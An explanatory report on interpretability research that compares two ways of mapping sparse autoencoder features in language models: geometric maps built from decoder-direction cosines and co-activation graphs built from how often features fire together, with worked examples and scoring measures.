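# Co-activation graphs and geometric similarity as two maps of the features in a language model

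## What is a map of features, and why can it be drawn in two ways?

A map of features is a chart of the concepts researchers have found inside a language model, with related concepts placed near each other or linked. Researchers find these concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the language model's internal activity. Each unit of the SAE is a feature. Ideally, a feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code, or a person torn between two choices. People draw maps because a large SAE has millions of features, too many to read one by one.

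Two features can be related in two ways, and each gives a different map. They may respond to the same stretches of text, or they may push the model's internal activity in similar directions. Some pairs are related in both ways and some in only one.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of a thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so we can measure the angles between directions in that space.

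Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along its direction, and the contributions of several concepts add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites the arithmetic of word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

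Early attempts at a simpler approach, reading the model's individual units (neurons) one at a time, went badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model that uses these directions can store many more features, but the features interfere with one another. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

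Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off in a tiny network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and spread them out as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

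In this first account, overlap between directions is a nuisance that the network keeps as small as it can. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that this account is incomplete when features are correlated, as they are in real text. They trained a small autoencoder to store which words occur in chunks of Wikipedia text, and found that overlap could help. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so a little leakage from one to the other improves the reconstruction. This controlled setting is far from a full language model, but the result gives a first reason to suspect that the two kinds of map are related.

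### What the sparse autoencoder does

Suppose a model does store its features as overlapping directions. To recover them, one has to find the directions and also work out, for each token, which few of them are in use. An SAE learns both by trying to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of parts:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for a token and $b$ is a bias, an offset that is the same for every token. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token, which is positive if the feature fires and zero if it does not. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, with length 1. In an invented example, the activation vector for "torn" in "she was torn between them" might be written as the bias, plus 4.0 times the direction of an "inner conflict" feature, plus 1.5 times the direction of a "past-tense narration" feature, with every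 other feature at zero.

The encoder is the half of the SAE that produces the activations. In the standard design it computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The feature fires only if $x$ reaches far enough along the encoder's own direction $w_i$ to clear a threshold, which $c_i$ sets. The decoder is the other half. It holds the directions $d_i$ and does the adding. Training adjusts both halves to lower the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total amount of activation, and the penalty drives most activations to zero.

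The vector that detects a feature, $w_i$, and the vector that writes it, $d_i$, would be the same if all features were perpendicular. When another feature points in a similar direction, the encoder vector has to tilt slightly away from that direction to avoid firing by mistake. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of only 0.57 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same feature, in an SAE trained on text embeddings, and the gap was wider for features with close neighbours. "The direction of a feature" could therefore mean either vector. On a geometric map it nearly always means the decoder direction, and this report uses it that way from here on.

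The method scales to large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so a map of these features cannot cover up to 35% of it. The SAEs also lacked features for some concepts. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

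A second limit is that the features belong to a particular SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that features differ between training runs even when the data is the same, so a map drawn after one run may contain points that have no counterpart in a map drawn after another.

Work published in 2026 challenged the case for SAEs. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for mixed neurons, and estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or its negative activations, taken separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay's standard for a single meaning is too low, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.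 Other evidence supports Cammarata. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularize SAEs, has moved its main effort from breaking models into components to nearer-term safety work, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

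Even if researchers went back to studying neurons instead of features, they would still have to ask how the two maps relate. Like a feature, a neuron fires on some tokens and not on others, and it writes along a fixed direction when it fires, so researchers could draw both maps for neurons too.

### Two records of every feature

If we run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, we can record how strongly each feature fires on each token in a table with one row per token and one column per feature. Most entries are zero. The column for "inner conflict" shows everywhere that feature fired in the text and how strongly. The SAE also contains a second record of the feature, its decoder direction, which is a list of numbers the same length as the activation vector.

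*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit of an SAE as the pair of its activation function and its decoder direction. Either one can be used to compare units.

Comparing columns gives a co-activation graph. Its nodes are features, and an edge joins two features if they fire together more often than a chosen threshold within a chosen window of text, such as a token, a sentence or a document. Comparing directions gives a geometric map, in which two features are neighbours if their decoder directions have high cosine similarity.

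The geometric map uses cosines computed directly from the SAE's weights, so it is fixed once training ends. Drawing it takes little computation because no text has to be run through the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) gives this as one reason for choosing decoder cosine similarity over activation similarity. The co-activation graph depends on the text used to make it, so a graph made from novels and a graph made from court judgments can have different edges even when the model, SAE and features are the same.

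In principle, the two records of a pair of features can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues compared units from two SAEs and proved that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. Two toy examples show that the same can happen inside a single SAE. In the first, one feature is replaced with two copies that have the same direction, one firing only in novels and the other only in court judgments. The sum in the formula does not change, so the reconstruction is as good as before, but the two copies have a cosine of 1 and never fire together. In the second, the model always uses two perpendicular directions together and in equal strength. Two features, one for each direction, reconstruct this perfectly, and they always fire together even though their cosine is 0.

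The usual training penalty is no higher for the copies than for the single feature they replaced. For the perpendicular pair, at strength 1 each, the penalty is 2, whereas one merged feature pointing halfway between them would produce the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.4. Training therefore somewhat favors merging features that always fire together, so a map of the SAE's features may show fewer such pairs than the model contains.

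A proof that two quantities can differ does not show how often they do. When Leask and colleagues compared features across two SAEs of the older model GPT-2, the two kinds of similarity were strongly correlated wherever the cosine was above 0.5, with one accounting for 87% of the variance in the other. However, most pairs of features have a cosine far below 0.5.

### Four relations between two features

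Two features can be more or less close in direction, and they can fire together more or less often. Choosing a cutoff for each measure gives four rough cases. The table pairs "inner conflict" with a different feature for each case, all invented for illustration.

| | Often fires with "inner conflict" | Seldom fires with "inner conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction close to it** | "reluctance to act" | "two laws that contradict each other" |
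| **Direction not close to it** | "a therapy session" | "closing brackets in Python code" |

A feature for being torn between two choices and a feature for reluctance would be linked on both maps, because passages about someone torn between choices are often about someone who hesitates, and the two ideas overlap in content. The first feature and one for Python brackets would be linked on neither map, and the same is true of nearly all pairs. An SAE with a million features has about 500 billion pairs, but if 300 features are active on a token, only about 45,000 pairs are active together there.

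The features for contradictory laws and inner conflict both involve two things in conflict, so a model might well reuse part of one representation for the other. But inner conflict comes up mostly in novels and diaries, and contradictory laws in legal writing, so a single page will rarely activate both features. The geometric map therefore links them, but the co-activation graph does not. The features for a therapy session and inner conflict often activate in the same conversations, because people in therapy talk about inner conflict all the time. But a therapy session is a setting and has little in common with the state of being torn, so only the co-activation graph links these two.

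These two cases suggest the working hypothesis that *co-activation shows contextual association and geometry shows representational overlap*. Under this hypothesis, features that fire together belong to the same situations, while features that point in similar directions share some content whatever the situation. This division may be too simple. If models arrange directions according to what occurs together, as the small autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues did, then part of what looks like shared content is context. The SAE may also produce some of the odd pairs itself, as with the copied feature above, where the split between novels and court judgments was not a property of the model.

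### Reading a published map

Both kinds of map are usually drawn as a cloud of labelled dots with clusters in it, and the caption is often the only clue to which kind it is. The best-known example, the feature neighbourhoods of Claude 3 Sonnet, is geometric. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine, and around an "inner conflict" feature they found features for opposing principles and legal conflict, among others. Decoder cosine measures whether two features write in similar directions, but as Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, it does not test whether they are active on the same tokens. The map is therefore not evidence that the legal conflict feature is active when Claude processes a story about a guilty conscience.

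Which map to use depends on the task. Someone who monitors a model for deception needs the co-activation graph to see which other features tend to be active alongside the deception feature. If the plan is instead to steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, the cosine similarities between feature directions are the better first guess at which other features will also change.

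Some pictures combine the two maps. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) plots the features of one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Each dot's position comes from the feature's decoder direction, flattened to two dimensions. Its colour comes from a grouping of features that fire within the same 256 tokens, which the researchers computed without using the positions. Two dots of the same colour at opposite ends of the picture represent features that fire in the same stretches of text but have different directions, while touching dots of different colours may represent features with similar directions that fire in different text.

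## What does it mean for two features to point in similar directions?

When two features with similar decoder directions fire, they change the SAE's reconstruction in nearly the same way, even if different text activates them. Researchers make a geometric map by scaling every decoder vector to length 1, computing the cosines between vectors, finding each feature's nearest neighbours, and flattening the result into a picture. Most of the distortion comes from the flattening, and readers usually see only the final picture.

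### From decoder vectors to neighbours

Once every vector has length 1, the cosine between two of them is their dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. The straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors then depends on the cosine alone:

$$\cos(i,j) = d_i \cdot d_j, \qquad \|d_i - d_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(i,j)$$

When decoder vectors are scaled to unit length, ranking neighbours by cosine or by distance gives the same list. The scaling matters because some SAEs allow decoder vectors of any length. Doubling a vector's length and halving its activation gives the same reconstruction, so the length can't be interpreted separately from the activation. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues counted the length as part of the activation and kept only the direction.

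Dead features, which practically never fire, should be removed from the map before anyone looks for neighbours. They still have decoder vectors, so a map made from the weights alone will include them. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the 34 million features did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 22 million points on its map would have no known meaning.

A nearest-neighbour list also leaves out opposites. Two features with a cosine of -1 are closely related in one sense, because they lie on the same line, but each ranks last when the other's neighbours are sorted by cosine. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored four features as two such pairs.

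### How large is a cosine of 0.3?

A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, which looks close to a right angle. Neighbouring directions in the toy network's pentagon had almost the same cosine, 0.31. Such a value is unremarkable in a plane, where two random directions have a cosine further from zero than 0.31 about 80% of the time.

In a space with many dimensions it is very unusual. To see why, take one direction as the first axis. Its cosine with a second, random direction is then just the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each square averages $1/d$. The coordinate itself is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero, and its standard deviation is

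$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is more than 14 standard deviations from zero.

A nearest neighbour needs a stricter test, because it is the best match among many candidates. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's space, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, and among a million, about 0.10. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 is still far closer than chance would produce.

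*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, compares two SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with 768 dimensions. One SAE had 1,536 features and the other had 768. Each contained a feature that fired strongly on the word "with", and the two features had a cosine of 0.99. A "make sure" feature in the larger SAE had no counterpart in the smaller one. The closest feature in the smaller SAE, with a cosine of 0.35, was for "suggest", "note" and "report". The next closest were a feature for "surely" and "no doubt" and one for "protect" and "security", both at about 0.30. The closest of 768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.12, so these weak similarities are probably not due to chance.

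These cosines are also small. At a cosine of 0.3, only 9% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Such a cosine is strong evidence that two features are related, but weak evidence that they are nearly the same.

The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, but activation vectors do not. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 95% of a layer's activation vectors typically fit into a region covering 1% to 33% of the sphere of possible directions, whereas evenly spread vectors would cover 95% of it. If decoder directions were similarly confined to 500 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines would more than double, to about 0.045. A safer baseline is the spread of cosines among randomly chosen pairs of decoder directions from the same SAE.

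A component shared by all the vectors would also raise every cosine. This problem is easiest to see in directions built without an SAE, such as those that *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) builds for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each direction is the model's average activation over stories about one emotion, minus the mean over all the emotions. Without the subtraction, every vector would contain whatever the stories had in common, and "guilty" and "calm" could look similar merely because both came from short stories.

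Researchers often treat two features as near-duplicates when their cosine similarity is above 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 45 degrees. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of this cutoff somewhat arbitrary, but they tested it by adding the 1,536 features of a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the reconstruction error. Of the 657 features whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of 0.7 or less, 628 reduced the error. Of the 879 with a closer match, 598 increased it, because the smaller SAE already held most of their information and adding it again made the reconstruction overshoot. A similarity above 0.7 is therefore a reasonable basis for suspecting duplication, though about a third of the features above the cutoff still reduced the error.

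### Why an average over all pairs says little about neighbours

An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of features. Suppose every feature has ten close neighbours at a cosine of 0.5, and its cosines with all the others average zero. The mean cosine over all pairs is then 0.0003, so the mean barely distinguishes an SAE whose features all sit in tight groups from one with no groups.

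There is an algebraic reason for this. If we add up all $N$ directions and square the length of the sum, we get

$$\Big\|\sum_i d_i\Big\|^2 = N + \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(i,j)$$

The mean cosine therefore depends only on the length of the sum of all the directions. It can show that the set as a whole leans one way, but not whether particular features point in similar directions.

Close pairs can be very rare. When Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data, only 81 of about 18.6 million pairs reached a cosine of 0.7. In SAEs trained on real language models, close pairs were also unevenly distributed. Zhang and Wang ranked features by dominance, the average share of a token's total activation that comes from the feature. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many partners with a cosine of 0.7 or above as the average feature. An average count over the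 whole SAE therefore understates how many near-duplicates the most dominant features have.

Features can have close neighbours without forming large, separate clusters. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to reorder the decoder matrix so that groups of similar features would appear as blocks, but no meaningful blocks emerged. The useful statistics for studying neighbours are each feature's highest or tenth-highest cosine similarity, compared with what random directions would give.

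### Why researchers compare decoders and not encoders

Comparing encoder vectors would produce a different map, because the encoders of two overlapping features tilt away from each other. The usual reason for preferring decoders, which Bussmann and Leask take from Neel Nanda, is that the decoder vector determines what the feature contributes to the rest of the model.

Zhang and Wang make a longer, two-part argument about redundancy, where an SAE uses two features for one concept. The first part is that an encoder's direction depends heavily on the need to keep the feature inactive on most inputs. Activation vectors cluster around a mean direction, so a feature whose encoder pointed that way would fire on almost everything. In the SAEs they measured, encoder vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean, at median angles of 88 to 93 degrees.

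Training tends to merge two features with the same encoder vector and threshold, because they always fire together at the same strength. That reason doesn't apply to features that share a decoder direction but fire at different times. Duplicates are therefore more likely to survive as features with similar decoder directions, and a map based on encoder vectors could miss them. Among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the mean encoder cosine was 0.43 for the most dominant quarter of features and 0.66 for the rest.

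The second part is more convincing than the first. Decoder vectors are also nearly perpendicular to the mean, at 90 to 94 degrees, so the angle barely distinguishes encoder vectors from decoder vectors. The encoder's threshold could also keep a feature inactive even if its vector pointed partly towards the mean.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether features with higher decoder cosine are more similar in meaning. They had a language model write a short explanation of each feature, based on the text that activated it most, and measured how similar the explanations were. Over 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation between decoder cosine and explanation similarity was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the SAEs. Pairs with higher cosine are therefore more alike in meaning on average, but the correlation is too weak to show how alike any one pair is. Because the explanations were based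 on text that activated the features, the test did not measure meaning independently of context.

A high decoder cosine does not prove that two features are redundant. Of the pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or above, about 30% fired in nearly the same places, while 21.5% fired in largely separate ones. Calling the second group redundant means giving more weight to what a feature writes than to where it fires.

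Sometimes features that point in similar directions don't even share a meaning. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings* compares an SAE trained on astronomy abstracts with one trained on computer science abstracts, and reports ten pairs of features with cosines above 0.95 but little overlap in meaning. One pair matched substructure in dark matter and galaxies with subgraphs (smaller networks inside a larger one), which have similar wording but different subjects. Such cases may be rarer within a single SAE for a language model, because these SAEs worked on text embeddings and each pair spanned two SAEs. They are still a good reason to read the text that activates two neighbouring features before deciding what they share.

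### What flattening does to the map

A list of neighbours is hard to take in, so researchers usually plot the features in two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE, two standard methods for high-dimensional data. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then moves the dots on the page, pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart. t-SNE turns the distances from each point into probabilities, which are higher for nearer points, and looks for an arrangement on the page that gives similar probabilities. Both methods give much more weight to keeping neighbours together than to preserving long distances.

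No method of drawing features in a plane can preserve all the distances between them. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Gemma's activation space has 2,304 perpendicular directions that are all the same distance apart, so a flat picture of them has to place some closer together than others, even though the actual distances are equal.

The plot also exaggerates differences in distance. By the formula above, two perpendicular features are 1.41 apart and two features with a cosine of 0.3 are 1.18 apart, which is only 16% closer. Yet in the plot, the two features with a cosine of 0.3 may touch while the two perpendicular features sit on opposite sides.

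There is therefore no fixed rule for converting distances on the page into cosines. Features whose dots touch are probably neighbours in the original space, and anyone with the decoder vectors can quickly check. The width of the gap between two clusters is much less informative. So is the size of a cluster, because both methods adjust for local crowding and tend to draw dense and sparse groups at similar sizes. Changing the random starting position or the number of neighbours considered can move whole clusters without changing the cosines.

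### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known geometric maps date from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues mapped the neighborhoods of several features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured closeness by the cosine between decoder directions and included features from all three of their SAEs, which was possible because all three were trained on the same layer. Combining the SAEs causes some of the crowding on these maps, since a broad feature in a small SAE often reappears as several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

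*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the features close to a Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still. Anthropic's announcement of the research lists more neighbours: the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*.

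The announcement describes the distance between features as based on "which neurons appeared in their activation patterns". By the technical paper's definition, this refers to the make-up of each feature's direction, though a reader could take it to mean that the features fire together.

This neighbourhood complicates the working hypothesis that geometry shows shared content and co-activation shows shared context. A governor, a basketball team and a thriller have little in common with a bridge except San Francisco. Either the city is part of the content of all four, or the directions partly reflect which things people write about together. Templeton and colleagues describe neighbours as sharing "a related meaning or context", which is consistent with both explanations.

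The neighbourhood of an immunology feature fits the hypothesis better. One cluster covers weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause them. In one direction on the plot, it is followed by particular illnesses such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then organ systems. In another direction are microscopic parts of the immune system and techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for immunity in the legal and social sense is well apart from all of these. An article about a politician's immunity from prosecution will seldom discuss antibodies, so these features more likely share the word, or the idea of protection, than the setting. The width of the gap is a property of the plot, and the researchers published no cosines between the clusters.

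The themes were less cleanly separated around the inner conflict feature. Features for balancing trade-offs lay near features for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were relatively far from these. The announcement also mentions relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

These features are all neighbours of inner conflict, but they are not necessarily neighbours of one another. If two features each have a cosine of 0.5 with a third, the cosine between them can be anything from -0.5 to 1. Guilt and legal conflict could each overlap with a different part of what the inner conflict feature represents and be unrelated to each other.

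Templeton and colleagues also chose the three neighbourhoods by picking features that interested them, and they did not count how many close neighbours had no apparent connection. Their conclusion that distance between decoder directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space" is reasonable for the cases they describe. The correlation of 0.42 that Zhang and Wang later found suggests that the mapping is indeed rough.

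Closeness here means the cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors, so it doesn't show whether the features fire together. To find that out, someone has to run text through the model and count how often both are active at once.

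## What does it mean for two features to fire together?

Two features fire together if both activate above a chosen threshold within the same window of text. To make a co-activation graph, researchers set the threshold and the window length, then count the windows in which each pair fires together. They turn the counts into scores, remove the weak links and look for groups among the features that are still connected. Different choices at these steps can produce very different graphs from the same features, and the window length usually matters most.

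### Deciding when a feature has fired

The simplest rule is that a feature fires whenever its activation is above zero. But a feature can be weakly active on text that has little to do with its usual meaning. Suppose a "guilt" feature reaches 8 in confessions and stays around 0.3 in half of all stories. If every activation above zero counts, it will fire in the same windows as nearly every feature related to storytelling, whereas with a cutoff of 1 it will fire only in confessions.

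Li and colleagues used a cutoff of 1 for Gemma-2-2b. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who made co-activation graphs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b in 2024, used a cutoff of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small to reduce noise. A single cutoff is crude, because features differ in how strongly they fire. A feature that never fires above 1.2 disappears from the graph at a cutoff of 1.5, while one that usually fires at 40 is hardly affected. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) instead gave each feature its own cutoff, based on how strongly it fired across all the sentences of their text.

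Past the threshold, most methods discard the strength of the activation. What remains is a table $X$ of ones and zeros, with a row for each window and a column for each feature. One matrix multiplication then gives every count at once:

$$C = X^{\top} X$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of windows in which features $i$ and $j$ both fire, and the diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is the number in which feature $i$ fires.

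### What the window changes

Whether two features count as firing together depends on the size of the window. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found seven features that each fired only on their own day of the week. A token is at most one word, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" never share a token, but they often appear together in a paragraph about opening hours.

In an invented corpus of 1,000 paragraphs with 100 tokens each, the "Monday" and "Tuesday" features each fire on 40 tokens, at most once per paragraph, and 20 paragraphs contain both days. If the window is a token, the features fire together in none of the 100,000 windows, so the co-activation graph has no link between them. If the window is a paragraph, they fire together in 20 windows, compared with 1.6 expected by chance, so the graph links them strongly.

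Features that fire on the same token describe different aspects of one word in its context, such as which day it names and whether a space comes before it. Features that fire in the same paragraph tend to relate to the same subject. Features that fire in the same document may have only the type of document in common, such as a recipe or a court judgment.

The longer the window, the more pairs of features will also share one by chance. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens and studied an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which 41 were active on an average token. The average feature therefore fired on about 0.25% of tokens. If those firings were scattered at random, such a feature would appear in about 47% of blocks. The true figure is lower because real firings come in bunches (a chess feature fires many times in a few articles).

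A long window can also hide the fact that two features fire close together. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used whole documents as windows and found that some pairs of features fired in the same documents mostly because they fired on the same token or on consecutive ones. Often both features in such a pair were poorly labelled and referred to the same concept. The researchers called these correlations trivial and filtered them out. Counting only by document could make them look like links between two separate ideas, so it helps to count the same pair at more than one window size.

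### Six ways to score a pair

Features that fire often tend to have high raw co-firing counts. Let $N$ be the number of windows, $n_i$ and $n_j$ the numbers of windows in which features $i$ and $j$ fire, and $n_{ij}$ the number in which both do. Two unrelated features would share about $n_i n_j / N$ windows by chance, so a good score has to take $n_i$ and $n_j$ into account. Li and colleagues compared the first five measures below. PMI comes from the study of which words occur together.

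- **Jaccard similarity** divides the shared windows by the windows in which at least one of the two features fires.
- **The Dice score** divides the shared windows by the average of the two features' counts.
- **The overlap coefficient** divides the shared windows by the count of the rarer feature.
- **The simple matching coefficient** is the fraction of all windows in which the two features agree, including those where neither fires.
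- **The phi coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. It is 1 if the features always fire together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they share fewer windows than chance would give.
- **Pointwise mutual information (PMI)** is the logarithm of the actual number of shared windows divided by the number expected by chance. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the pair shares twice as many windows relative to chance.

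The table applies them to two invented pairs over 10,000 windows. The features in pair A fire in 100 and 200 windows, and fire together in 60. The features in pair B fire in 5,000 windows each, and fire together in 2,600.

| Measure | Formula | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | $n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j-n_{ij})$ | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Dice | $2n_{ij}/(n_i+n_j)$ | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Overlap | $n_{ij}/\min(n_i,n_j)$ | 0.60 | 0.52 |
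| Simple matching | $(N-n_i-n_j+2n_{ij})/N$ | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Phi | $(N n_{ij}-n_i n_j)/\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}$ | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| PMI | $\log_2\big(N n_{ij}/(n_i n_j)\big)$ | 4.9 bits | 0.06 bits |

Jaccard ranks pair B first, while phi and PMI rank pair A first by a wide margin, because they account for the overlap expected by chance and Jaccard does not. Pair A would share 2 windows by chance but shares 60, thirty times as many. Pair B would share 2,500 but shares 2,600, only 4% more. If the windows are independent, an excess of 100 is about four standard deviations, so pair B's association is probably real but tiny.

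The Jaccard similarity expected of two unrelated features depends on how often each one fires. If each fires in half of all windows, it is 0.33, so pair B's 0.35 is barely above chance. For pair A, the chance level is below 0.01. Clarke and colleagues and Winnicki and colleagues both chose Jaccard partly to keep very common features from dominating. It does this better than raw counts would, but pair B shows that it doesn't fully correct for how common the features are.

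Dice always gives the same ranking as Jaccard, because one can be calculated from the other. Simple matching is a poor choice for features that are silent most of the time. Two features that each fire in ten windows and never share one would score 0.998, higher than pair A.

The overlap coefficient is useful when one feature is much more general than the other. Suppose a "beagle" feature fires in 100 windows and an "animal" feature fires in 5,000, including all 100 of the beagle windows. The overlap is 1, but Jaccard is 0.02, phi is 0.10 and PMI is 1 bit. Phi can't reach 1 unless the two features fire equally often, so it can be low even when the specific feature never fires without the general one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used a one-sided score for a similar purpose, dividing the number of shared windows by the number in which one chosen feature fires. In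 this example, the score would be 1 when dividing by the beagle count and 0.02 when dividing by the animal count.

Jiang and colleagues considered a measure equivalent to the overlap coefficient. They found it easier to interpret than PMI, but it doesn't correct for how common each feature is. It also gave so many pairs high scores that it was hard to choose a cutoff. They settled on normalised PMI, which divides PMI by $-\log_2(n_{ij}/N)$, the highest value it could have for that number of shared windows. Normalised PMI is 1 for features that always fire together and 0 for unrelated ones. Pair A scores 0.66 and pair B 0.03.

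For a general-purpose graph, phi is a sensible default because zero means the same thing for rare and common features. It is less effective at detecting features that fire together less often than chance predicts. If pair A's features never shared a window, phi would be only -0.01, because only two shared windows would be expected by chance.

### From scores to groups

A graph that keeps every score above zero is too dense to read. Clarke and colleagues, who counted by token, still had very many weak links after applying Jaccard. They repeatedly raised or lowered a cutoff until deleting every link below it left no connected group with more than 200 features. Most features then had no links. A small fraction formed groups, which were smaller in SAEs with more features.

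This cutoff limits the size of the groups and doesn't test whether a link could be due to chance. An isolated feature may therefore have real partners whose links fell just below the cutoff. Clarke and colleagues compared the counts with chance directly and found that many pairs shared tokens much less often than unrelated features would, while some shared them more often.

Keeping each feature's strongest neighbours, as Winnicki and colleagues did, creates the opposite problem. A feature whose links are all moderate stays in the graph, but some of the links kept may be strong only compared with that feature's other links.

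*Disentangling Dense Embeddings* (2024) took a third approach, using one scientific abstract as the window. It removed scores below 0.1 and kept a maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects the features without forming a loop. It then pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. This produced "feature families", typically of five to seven features, in which a general parent has several more specific children. Because a tree has no loops, it can keep only two of the three links between three features that all fire together, and the missing link could look like evidence that two of the features are unrelated.

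The methods so far mostly decide which links to keep, whereas community detection divides a graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which looks for a division that cuts as little link strength as possible while avoiding very small groups. When they set the number of groups to two, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three, the English group split. The number of groups is not a finding, because the researcher chooses it beforehand and the method would return three groups even if the features had no natural division into three.

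Features in the same group also don't have to fire together, so only the individual links show which pairs do. In GPT-2 Small, the seven weekday features formed one group because an eighth feature was linked to each of them, even though no two of the seven fired on the same token.

### What distorts the graph

Some features fire on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts them into several kinds, including some that track a token's position within a sentence or paragraph and some that fire on meaningful words. These features may well do something useful in the model, but they reveal little about the subject of a text. They fire in almost every long window, so Jaccard similarity links them to one another whatever the text is about. Two features that fire independently, each in 90% of windows, have a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, while their phi and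 PMI are both zero.

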